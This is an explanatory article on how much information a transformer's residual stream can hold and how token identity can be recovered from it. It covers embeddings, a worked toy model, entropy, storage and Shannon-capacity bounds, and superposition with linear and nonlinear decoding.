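# How much information a transformer's residual stream holds, and how token identity is recovered from it

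## What the residual stream is and how a token enters it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Between input and output, the network keeps a vector for each position, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It is a list of numbers, which may be hundreds long in a small model and more than ten thousand long in a large one. Later layers get all their information about the text from these vectors, so it matters how much one vector can hold and whether the token at a position can still be recovered from it dozens of layers later.

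### From text to a starting vector

A model works with a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. OpenAI's older GPT-3 has 50,257, according to the lecture notes *Transformers*. Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in the list. Here, "token identity" means the number at a given position, which identifies the vocabulary entry there.

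A token's ID number selects one row of the embedding matrix, a learned table with a row for every token. Each row has *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12,288 in GPT-3. A copy of the row becomes the residual stream at that position. GPT-3 also adds a vector that encodes the position, while models that use the now common rotary method supply position inside the attention layers instead of adding it to the stream. In a rotary model, the starting vector therefore depends only on the token, and anyone with the table could identify the token by finding the matching row, but this becomes harder once the first layer changes the vector.

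A toy model illustrates the steps with simple arithmetic. It has a four-token vocabulary, a width of 2 and hand-picked weights. The embeddings are (1, 1) for "the", (1, −1) for "cat", (−1, 1) for "sat" and (−1, −1) for "down".

### What each layer adds

A transformer layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward layer then transforms each position's vector separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the "pre-norm" arrangement, in which a normalisation step precedes each part. In symbols:

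$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{w_i}$$

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(N(h_1^{(\ell-1)}), \ldots, N(h_i^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(\ell)}\big(N(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

$$z_i = U\,N(h_i^{(L)})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, $E_{w_i}$ is its row in the embedding matrix, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at that position after layer $\ell$ of $L$. The tilde marks the residual stream within a layer after attention has added its output but before the feed-forward layer has. $N$ is normalisation, $U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $z_i$ is the list of scores for the next token.

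Several attention heads run in parallel. Each head computes weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1 over the current and earlier positions $j$, and contributes the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V N(h_j)$ to the attention output, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The feed-forward layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. $W_1$ maps the input $x$ to a larger set of hidden numbers, called neurons, σ applies a nonlinear function to each, and $W_2$ maps the result back to width *d*. These formulas omit bias terms. In the original 2017 transformer, the width was 512 and the hidden layer had 2,048 neurons.

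Normalisation keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and multiplies by learned scale factors. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean first. Either way, the layer receives the stream's direction but not its length, since doubling every coordinate does not change the normalised vector. Normalisation does not rescale the stream itself, because the layer adds its output to the unnormalised vector.

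In the text "the cat", the stream at the second position starts at (1, −1). The toy model has one layer. Its single attention head weights both positions equally, and its matrices turn any vector (*x*, *y*) into (0, 2*x*). Both embeddings have 1 as their first coordinate, so the attention output is (0, 2) and the stream moves to (1, 1). The feed-forward layer has one neuron, which computes *x* + *y* if that is positive and zero otherwise, then subtracts the result from the first coordinate. Here *x* + *y* is 2, so the layer adds (−2, 0) and the stream ends at (−1, 1). The stream has a root mean square of 1 at every step, so normalisation doesn't change it.

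The unembedding matrix also has one row per token. The model scores a token by multiplying its row and the final vector coordinate by coordinate, then adding the products. If the toy model reuses its embeddings as unembedding rows, "sat" scores 2, "the" and "down" score 0, and "cat" scores −2. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities, which gives "sat" about 78 per cent.

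The final vector is identical to the embedding of "sat", the predicted token, so comparing it with the embedding table gives no evidence of "cat". This toy example exaggerates the effect, but training does push the last layers towards the next token, because the model has to output it. Even with no layers in between, the unembedding would not return the input token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a transformer without layers does best when its embedding and unembedding matrices together approximate the log-probabilities of token pairs, so that "Barack" yields a high score for "Obama". They warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding.

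### The stream as a communication channel

The same paper, from the AI company Anthropic, popularised the picture of the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far, and does no processing of its own. A layer can pass its result to later layers only through that sum, where the result stays unless a later layer adds its negative. An attention head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads in a wide model can write to separate parts of the stream without disturbing each other.

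Elhage and colleagues infer from this picture that the stream's bandwidth must be in very high demand. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers have already written to the stream, which makes 100 neurons for every dimension, and the remaining layers have as many neurons that will read from it. At a width of 4,096, that comes to 409,600 neurons on each side. They conclude that the stream must carry its contents in superposition, with more items than dimensions. They also report hints that some neurons erase what they read, since their output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

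The count shows crowding but does not measure how much information the stream holds, because many neurons are silent on any given token, others may duplicate each other, and a coordinate can take far more than two values. The same paper also reports that token embeddings in wide models lie mostly within a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other content.

Recent work on model design gives the bandwidth argument some experimental support. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) starts from the related concern that, because every layer reads the same stream, a feature written early has to compete with everything written later. The team trained 25-billion-parameter models on 560 billion tokens and widened the stream to four parallel branches while leaving the layers at their old width. With fixed mixing weights, the training loss (the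 model's average prediction error) fell from 1.617 to 1.596, and the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 50.9 to 52.5. Letting the read and write weights vary with the content lowered the loss by only another 0.002 but raised the benchmark average by two more points. How layers read and write the stream therefore seems to matter as well as its width. *GHC* (2026) argues that widening the stream doesn't let a layer take in more of it if the layer's input stays the same width. In its experiments, a design with wider reads and writes kept improving from four streams to eight, while an earlier design stalled. These results don't measure capacity in bits, and extra branches may help training in other ways. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as in the equations above.

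The transformer architecture gives no special meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match leaves the model's function unchanged, so a token's embedding is best thought of as a direction. Trained models depart from this somewhat. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer. Models they trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed just as well, so the extreme coordinates are not needed. They tentatively attributed these coordinates to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each weight on its own scale. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this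 explanation, because a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent showed no such coordinates.

### Whether the stream is linear

Layers only add to the stream, but John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this does not make the stream linear in a useful sense. People often call it linear because of the addition, and use that to justify reading and editing it with simple linear tools. If someone adds a vector *v* to the stream at a middle layer, every later layer recomputes its output from the altered input, through a nonlinear feed-forward layer and a normalisation. The resulting shift in the final vector can be almost anything, rather than *v* or some simple function of it.

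The toy model behaves this way. Adding (0, −2) to the stream just after attention changes it from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The neuron then computes zero, so the final vector is (1, −1), a total shift of (2, −2). Hewitt adds that the property cannot matter much, because a network without residual connections is also "linear" in its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others.

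One of his supporting points depends on where the model applies normalisation. He writes the feed-forward layer with a normalisation after its output, whereas in the pre-norm equations above the output is an exact weighted sum of the columns of $W_2$. Those weights depend nonlinearly on the input even in the pre-norm design, and his main objection still applies.

The objection changes little about capacity, since the number of states a vector can take does not depend on how the layers produced it, but it matters a good deal for reading tokens out. The embedding of "cat" is one of the terms in the toy model's final sum, (1, −1) + (0, 2) + (−2, 0), but the resulting vector does not store those terms separately. The architecture also does not guarantee that tokens can be read out by applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. Hewitt makes one firm exception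 for the last layer, where the log-probabilities are a linear function of the (normalised) vector, up to a constant. At other layers, experiments have to show whether a linear method works, and he grants that such methods often do to some extent.

### Bits and information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of an uncertain quantity *X*, written *H*(*X*), is the average number of bits needed to settle it:

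$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 2 bits, so identifying the token takes two yes-or-no questions. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy drops to 1.75 bits, because asking about the most likely token first lowers the average number of questions.

Conditional entropy, *H*(*X* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. Mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*), is how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X* on average. Suppose a text begins with "the" and its second token, *X*, is equally likely to be any of the four tokens. Let *Y* be the toy model's vector at the second position.

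| Second token | Vector before the layer | Vector after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (−0.79, 3) |
| cat | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| sat | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| down | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Before the layer, all four vectors differ, so *Y* contains the full 2 bits of information about the token. After it, "cat" and "sat" have the same vector. For "sat", the attention output is zero because the first coordinates of "the" and "sat" cancel, and the neuron then outputs zero as well. Half the time, the token is "cat" or "sat", which are equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The rest of the time, the vector identifies the token. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is 1.5 bits. No later computation on this vector alone can recover the missing half bit.

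### Four separate questions

The amount of information a vector could store depends only on how many distinct states it has, so a large capacity is no evidence that a particular piece of information is there. If the toy model keeps each coordinate in 16 bits, its two coordinates can hold 32 bits, sixteen times the 2 bits needed to identify one of four tokens, yet the layer above still lost half a bit.

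What can be decoded depends on the decoder. Someone who picks the embedding row closest to the final vector will get "sat" for three of the four tokens and "down" for the fourth, and so be right half the time. Someone who has the table above and guesses between "cat" and "sat" will be right three times in four, using the same vectors.

Whether the vector determines the input depends on the model's function, not on any decoder. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The toy layer is not injective, because it gives "the cat" and "the sat" the same vector. But it has hand-picked weights, so this example doesn't show how often trained weights do the same.

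The residual stream can hold information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the toy model had a third coordinate that held the token's number, from 1 to 4, and every weight that would read or change that coordinate were zero. An observer could identify the token every time, but the coordinate would affect the layers and the unembedding only through the scale that normalisation applies.

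## Bits needed to name a token and bits a vector can hold

Naming one of |V| equally likely tokens takes log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size, because each yes-or-no question can halve the list of candidates. That is 15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 17.0 bits for Llama 3's 128,256. Doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit. BLOOM has 250,880 tokens according to *AdaptBPE* (2026), nearly twice as many as Llama 3, and naming one takes 17.9 bits.

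### Why real text needs fewer bits

Using log₂|V| bits for every token is efficient only if all tokens are equally likely, and in real text a few are very common. Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, trained tokenizers with a vocabulary of 16,000 on English web text and counted the tokens in a separate sample of 10 million characters. If all tokens were equally frequent, the entropy would be 14.0 bits per token. With byte-pair encoding, the method behind the GPT tokenizers, the actual entropy was about 10.5 bits, or three-quarters of the maximum.

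Context lowers the figure much further, because the preceding text often leaves few plausible continuations. If a language model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, a suitable code can store that token in −log₂ *p* bits. The expected code length can't be lower than the text's true conditional entropy, so a model's average code length is an upper estimate of that entropy.

Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, report that the open model Pythia 6.9B has an average loss of 2.26 nats, or about 3.3 bits, on a varied collection of test texts. A nat is the unit given by natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. When a tokenizer splits a word, they add up the losses of its pieces, so the loss per token may be slightly lower. The smallest Pythia model they compared, with 160 million parameters, averaged 6.2 bits on the same texts.

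Newer models given longer contexts need even fewer bits. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the code length of web text kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a floor. They also consider a simplified case in which all the words of a text depend on one hidden variable, much like a topic, and conclude that the entropy left once this variable is known must be under half a bit per character. At the 4.79 characters per token they measured for Llama 3.2 1B, this is less than 2.4 bits per token. The bits are also spread unevenly across tokens, since a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain as the context gets longer.

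Erdogan and colleagues report even lower figures, near zero after four preceding tokens, but they estimated the probabilities from the same sample they scored. A given run of five tokens rarely occurs twice in a sample of that size, so the last token seems fully predictable from the first four when it isn't.

For recovering an arbitrary token, 17 bits is a safer figure to compare with a vector's capacity than the average of 2 to 4 bits, because a 17-bit fixed-length code covers every Llama 3 token, common or rare. An average can hide high losses on rare words. When Chung and Kim enlarged the vocabulary of an 85-million-parameter model from 24,000 to 196,000, naming a token outright took 3 more bits, yet the average loss fell slightly because the model predicted common words better. On the 20,000 rarest words, the loss rose from 16.1 to 19.3 bits. That is more than the 17.6 bits needed to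 name any of 196,000 tokens outright, because the model gave those words less than an equal share of the probability. The average also depends on the preceding text, which an observer with only the vector doesn't have.

### The storage bound

A vector with *d* coordinates of *b* bits each has *d·b* bits in all, and so 2^(*d·b*) possible patterns. There are |V|^*L* different sequences of *L* tokens. If every sequence is to have its own pattern, |V|^*L* can't exceed 2^(*d·b*). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the token limit that Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use as their theoretical maximum:

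$$L \le \frac{d \cdot b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

A vector with 2,048 coordinates, the width of the smallest Llama 3 model, can hold 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits at 16 bits per coordinate. Naming a token takes 16.97 bits, so this is enough for 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors are twice as wide and can hold 65,536 bits, or about 3,862 tokens. When Kuratov and colleagues trained single vectors to make this model reproduce a text, they reached 1,568 tokens.

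The same counting limit applies to prompts. There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than there are 16-bit patterns at this width, so some prompts must produce the same final vector. The count doesn't show which prompts these are or whether anyone would write them.

In "latent reasoning", a model passes vectors instead of words from one step to the next. Discussions of it often treat the maximum number of bits a vector can store as the number it transmits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 coordinates, and calls this a roughly 2,700-fold gap in bandwidth. This assumes that a model can set every bit of the vector independently and that the next step can read them all.

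The figure for tokens is also an upper limit. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that 281 bits fit into 17 tokens of a 150,000-token vocabulary. But in its tests of AI agents that keep written notes, the most compact ordinary-language notes that a model could still read took about 20 tokens per item. A shorter code, at about 10.5 tokens per item, led to more reading errors.

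### Why the bound is too high

The storage bound counts every bit pattern of a floating-point number as equally usable, but some patterns are far more likely than others. Each number has a sign bit, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that gives its digits. Of the common 16-bit formats, fp16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while bfloat16 has 8 and 7, as the format table in *lattice hypothesis* shows. Both reserve some patterns for infinities and invalid results, but excluding these lowers the bound by fewer than 200 bits across 4,096 coordinates.

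Unused exponents reduce the capacity much more. A bfloat16 exponent can range over more than 250 powers of two, but a typical coordinate's values span only a few. If a coordinate follows a bell curve, its sign holds 1 bit of information, its fraction nearly 7 and its exponent only about 2.5. The total is about 10.5 bits instead of 16, or about 43,000 bits for 4,096 coordinates. Any correlation between coordinates lowers it further.

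Normalisation directly removes little information. Layer normalisation fixes a vector's mean and length, which removes two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and RMSNorm fixes only the length, which removes one. Normalisation has a larger effect on how strongly a model can write to the stream. Each layer receives only the stream's direction, so one item can become more prominent only at the expense of the others.

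*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more realistic form of the bound, $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$ bits per vector. Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of effective coordinates, which replaces the full width, and *B* is the number of values a reader can distinguish in each coordinate, which replaces the stored bits. If 1,024 of Llama-3.1-8B's coordinates were effective and each had 16 distinguishable values, the vector would hold 4,096 bits, or about 241 tokens. The formula still assumes that every combination of values can occur, and neither $d_{\text{eff}}$ nor *B* is easy to measure in a trained model. *B* depends on the noise in the values, which information theory has a standard way to treat.

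### Capacity when other content acts as noise

Suppose that a token contributes a vector whose coordinates have an average square of *P*, its power, and that everything else in the stream adds noise with power *N*. In many dimensions, the length of random noise is almost constant, at about √(*dN*). Adding it therefore moves the token's vector to somewhere near the surface of a small sphere of that radius. All the possible sums lie within a larger sphere of radius √(*d*(*P* + *N*)). Volume grows as the *d*-th power of the radius, so about (1 + *P*/*N*)^(*d*/2) small spheres fit inside the large one without much overlap. Each can stand for a different message, and the logarithm of their number is Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

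$$C = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

The ratio *P*/*N* is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. *GRIP* (2026) applies the formula to a language model whose reasoning steps pass through a vector of four numbers with added noise. When the signal and noise are about equally strong, the capacity is (4/2) × log₂ 2 = 2 bits, the low end of the paper's range of 2 to 4 bits.

At a width of 4,096, a very weak signal is enough to identify a token:

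| Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity in bits | Equivalent in Llama 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 121 |
| 0.1 | 282 | 16.6 |
| 0.01 | 29.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.0058 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

If the token's contribution has 1 per cent of the noise's power, and so a tenth of its length, the capacity is 2,048 × log₂ 1.01, or about 29 bits. A capacity of 17 bits requires log₂(1 + SNR) = 17/2,048, or an SNR of about 0.0058, so the noise can be more than 170 times as powerful as the signal. At that level, a single coordinate carries almost no information about the token, but all 4,096 together can carry enough to identify it. A token's identity therefore isn't necessarily lost when its embedding makes up only a tiny part of a later vector.

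The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every coordinate and independent of the signal. It also assumes that the messages are well spread out and that the decoder knows all of them and finds the best match. Shannon's result is a limit for very long codes, so a vector of 4,096 coordinates needs a somewhat stronger signal than the formula gives to identify a token reliably.

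A trained model meets these conditions only roughly. Training optimizes its token vectors for prediction rather than for use as a code, which probably lowers the capacity. Uneven noise can raise it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found a few dozen coordinates with extreme values in the stream, and these can account for much of the total power while the other coordinates have fairly low power. A token written into the low-power coordinates would be easier to read than the overall signal-to-noise ratio suggests.

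### Noise and precision in a deterministic network

A transformer's forward pass has no randomness in Shannon's sense, because the same input and the same order of arithmetic always produce the same vectors. Noise therefore has to mean whatever in the vector a particular readout can't separate from the signal, which could be either rounding errors or unrelated content.

A forward pass rounds at every step, and *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the resulting error. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2025) identifies conditions under which attention amplifies such errors, but proves that residual connections dampen their build-up with depth. Rounding a normally distributed coordinate to bfloat16 once adds an error with about three-millionths of the coordinate's power. A 32-layer model adds to its residual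 stream 64 times. If 64 such errors accumulated without the layers amplifying them, Shannon's formula would still give about 25,000 bits at a width of 4,096.

Unrelated content is a far stronger source of noise than rounding error, so noise, rather than numerical precision, arguably limits the stream. An 8-bit format with three fraction bits halves the storage bound and multiplies the power of the rounding error by 256, to about 0.07 per cent of the coordinate's power. But for a token at 1 per cent of the power of everything else, the capacity falls only from 29.40 to 29.38 bits, because other content already obscured the lost digits. This would help explain why engineers can often run models at reduced precision with little loss of quality.

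The argument's weak point is that unrelated content isn't truly random. A decoder that can work out what else is in the vector can subtract it, leaving only the rounding error. The 29-bit calculation therefore applies only to decoders that treat the rest of the stream as noise, while the limit set by precision applies to all decoders. Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors that held only the text to be reproduced, and the model still recovered well under half of the storage bound. Unrelated content can't account for that gap, so some of it must come from limits on what the model can decode.

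Murphy (2026), in *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm*, tested how much precision a model needs by adding noise. GPT-2 small reads its residual stream at 25 points, two in each of its 12 layers and one before the output. At every point, Murphy normalised the vector, added Gaussian noise and normalised it again. Murphy then retrained the model to match the original's predictions under a fixed total information budget, which the model learned how to divide. Its predictions stayed close to the original's when the total was above roughly 10,000 nats and steadily worsened below that.

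A total of 10,000 nats, spread evenly over the 25 reads, is about 577 bits per read, or 0.75 bits for each of the model's 768 coordinates. Storing each coordinate at 16 bits would allow 12,288 bits. The 577 bits are still 37 times the number needed to name a GPT-2 token, and they are an upper bound on what passes through a read, because the calculation assumes that the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. The actual split was uneven, with the most precision in the final read and usually less in attention reads than in feed-forward reads. Murphy cautions that an unmodified transformer has no such built-in noise. The result shows that a retrained GPT-2 can work with coarse reads, but the original may keep finer distinctions that hardly affect its predictions.

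*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) attempts to measure the information in unmodified vectors. It uses a second network to convert the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B into binary codes, and estimates the entropy from those codes. At each layer, the estimated entropy rose with the length of the preceding text and then levelled off, after more text in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth. But it used 262,144 sentences, and a sample of that size can directly show at most log₂ 262,144 = 18 bits of entropy. Any higher estimate depends on assumptions about how the bits of the code combine, and the second network may also limit the estimate.

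Noise matters more when a vector is reused over many steps. When a model generates text, it feeds only the chosen token back to the first layer, so it passes on at most log₂|V| bits of the final vector's information. This also removes small errors, because the next step starts from an exact row of the embedding table. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fed the final vector back along with the token. Its one-billion-parameter models matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, which suggests that the vector holds useful information beyond the token. In an early version, the feedback became unstable when repeated for more steps than the training had covered. Training on longer feedback sequences in 3 per cent of the batches kept the model stable through 30 steps.

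## How many token directions fit in one vector

A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Llama 3 has 31 times as many tokens, so their directions can only fit in superposition, where they are nearly perpendicular but overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, the error that other stored items add when a decoder reads one of them.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts items as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder of a stated type can still read each one to a stated accuracy. The number of items that fit therefore depends on the decoder.

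### How much random directions overlap

Seventeen coordinates are enough to give every Llama 3 token a different vector. The post *Binary encoding as a simple explicit construction* numbers the items and writes each number in binary, with −1 in place of 0, which allows 131,072 patterns in seventeen coordinates. But two patterns that differ in only one coordinate have an overlap (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) of 15/17, or about 0.88, so a small error could turn one token into another.

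Using all 4,096 coordinates spreads the tokens much further apart. Suppose a coin toss sets each coordinate of each token's vector to +1/64 or −1/64. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so every vector has length 1. The dot product of two vectors is a sum of 4,096 terms, each equal to +1/4,096 or −1/4,096 at random. A sum of *n* random signs typically has size √*n*, here 64, so the dot product typically has size 64/4,096 = 1/64, or 0.016. For vectors of any width *d*, the typical size is 1/√*d*, and directions drawn uniformly from the sphere give the same result.

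With so many tokens, some overlaps will be larger. The chance that a given overlap exceeds *t* is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The expected number of other tokens whose overlap with a particular token exceeds *t* is therefore at most $|V|e^{-dt^2/2}$, which falls to one when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln|V|}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 11.76}{4096}} \approx 0.076$$

This slightly overestimates the largest overlap between one token and any other. The vocabulary has about 8 billion pairs of tokens, and by the same reasoning the largest overlap among them would be √(4 ln|V|/*d*), or 0.107. The closest two tokens would then be about 84 degrees apart.

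Width affects the largest overlap far more than the number of directions does, because that number enters only through its logarithm. With ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, each direction's largest overlap with any other would be about 0.085. With 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, it would be 0.17.

### Storing several tokens as a sum

A vector that holds one token is easy to decode. The decoder takes its dot product with every token's direction, and the stored token scores 1 while no other scores much above 0.076. Now suppose that a vector *s* is the sum of the directions $a_w$ of *k* different tokens, which form the set *S*. The score of any token *v* is

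$$a_v \cdot s = \mathbf{1}[v \in S] + \sum_{w \in S,\; w \neq v} a_v \cdot a_w$$

The first term is 1 if *v* is in the set and 0 otherwise. The second is the interference. How many tokens fit depends on how much interference is acceptable, and three reasonable ways to set that limit give very different answers for Llama 3's vocabulary at a width of 4,096.

A guarantee for every combination has to hold in the worst case, where every overlap is as large as the largest pair's and shifts the score in the harmful direction. A stored token then scores at least 1 − 0.107(*k* − 1), and an absent one at most 0.107*k*. Stored tokens are certain to score highest if 2*k* − 1 is less than 1/0.107, or 9.3, which allows up to 5 tokens. With five, stored tokens score at least 0.57 and absent ones at most 0.54. This limit is somewhat conservative because most pairs overlap much less than the worst one.

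In a typical combination, the overlaps have random signs and largely cancel. The interference then grows with √*k* instead of *k*, and its typical size is √(*k*/*d*). Over the whole vocabulary, the largest interference is about 0.076√*k*. If the decoder accepts every token that scores above one half, this must stay below 0.5, which gives

$$k < \frac{d}{8\ln|V|} \approx 43$$

With 43 tokens in the vector, the interference has a typical size of 0.10, so an absent token passes the cut-off only if its interference is nearly five times that size. Each absent token has about a 1 in 2 million chance of passing, and with 128,000 of them, at least one passes in about 7 per cent of combinations.

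The rough ceiling is the number of tokens at which the largest interference equals 1, the score of a typical stored token. This number is *k* = *d*/(2 ln|V|), or about 174. At that point many stored tokens score lower than the best absent one, so the decoder can no longer return the whole set correctly. The figure agrees with Shannon's formula. Each of 174 equally strong tokens has about 1/174 of the others' combined power, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.0058, which gives a capacity of 17 bits.

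Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a limit for typical combinations with an explicit failure rate. If the directions are random, every score is within ε of its correct value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|V|}{\delta}$$

A width of 4,096 allows 30 tokens with an error of at most one half and a failure rate of 1 per cent. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 items and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached the one predicted by assuming that interference follows a bell curve, as the estimate of 43 does. Normalisation does not change these limits, because it scales the stored tokens and the interference by the same factor.

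Unequal strengths make a bigger difference. Suppose one token has strength 0.25 and the others have strength 1, and the decoder lowers its cut-off to 0.125, half the weak token's strength. The interference stays below this cut-off only if the vector holds at most two full-strength tokens besides the weak one. A decoder can do better by finding the strong tokens first and subtracting them.

### Order and position

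Addition gives the same result in any order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum. The scores show which tokens are present, and a token that occurs twice has a score near 2. But no decoder can recover the order of the tokens from a plain sum, however precise its arithmetic.

To keep the order of tokens, a model has to make each token's direction depend on its position, for example by applying a different rotation at each one. "Dog" in the first position and "dog" in the third then count as separate items. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010), a paper on sending messages over noisy channels, similarly divides a dictionary of vectors into sections and adds up one vector from each. A vector's section identifies which part of the message it belongs to.

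Keeping positions apart reduces capacity only slightly. With *k* positions, there are *k*|V| possible items instead of |V|, but the number of items affects capacity only through its logarithm. With a cut-off at one half, the limit falls from 43 tokens to about 33. Since the vector now also holds the order, the total information stays almost the same, at about 560 bits for 33 ordered tokens and 554 bits for 43 unordered ones.

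### Linear and nonlinear decoding

All the limits so far apply to linear decoding, in which each token's score is a single dot product with the vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, examine the effect of this restriction. They distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as one claim even though a vector can have the first property without the second. Linear representation means that the vector is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the strength of its item. Linear accessibility means that a fixed probe vector for each item can recover that strength, to within an error ε, by a dot product.

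Suppose there are *m* possible items, of which at most *k* are present at once. If the decoder can use any method, classical results from the field of compressed sensing show that a width of

$$d = O\!\left(k\log\frac{m}{k}\right)$$

is enough to recover every combination exactly. The *O* means "up to a constant factor". One suitable method, basis pursuit, considers all the ways of producing the observed vector from the known directions and picks the one with the smallest total strength. With linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that the necessary width lies between

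$$\Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad O_\epsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right)$$

where Ω marks a lower limit in the same sense, and the constants depend on ε. In both cases the number of possible items can grow exponentially with the width. The difference is in how many can be present together, since linear decoding needs a width that grows roughly with the square of *k*.

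The proof of the upper limit resembles the calculation that gave five tokens. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/*k*, then *k* tokens cannot cause an error above ε, even if all their overlaps add up. Overlaps shrink only as 1/√*d*, so making them *k* times smaller takes *k*² times the width.

The proof of the lower limit has to rule out every possible choice of directions and probes. It starts with a table of how strongly each item's probe responds to each item's direction. For a perfect decoder, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But a table computed from vectors of width *d* has rank at most *d*, so no more than *d* of its rows are linearly independent. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table of low rank cannot have ones on the diagonal and only very small numbers elsewhere.

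Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to parts of the table. If the width is too small, every group of *m*/(4*k* + 1) items contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*. For five tokens out of 128,256, each group has about 6,100 tokens. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, there are enough of these pairs that at least one probe must respond to 2*k* other items by more than ε/*k* each. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign, so a vector that stores those *k* items produces an error above ε and the decoder fails.

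Because of the extra factor of *k*, the upper-limit construction needs about 188*k*² dimensions for Llama 3's vocabulary, with random directions and a maximum error of one half. A guarantee for every set of 43 tokens would take about 348,000 dimensions, 85 times the width of Llama-3.1-8B, although the model's 4,096 dimensions are enough for most sets of that size.

The importance of the guarantee depends on which combinations of tokens occur. Failures would be rare enough to ignore if tokens were combined at random, but real text puts related words together. Related words tend to have similar directions, so combinations that cause failures may be more common in real text. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can reinforce each other when they occur together. The same overlap makes it harder to tell that "December" is absent from a text about Christmas in July.

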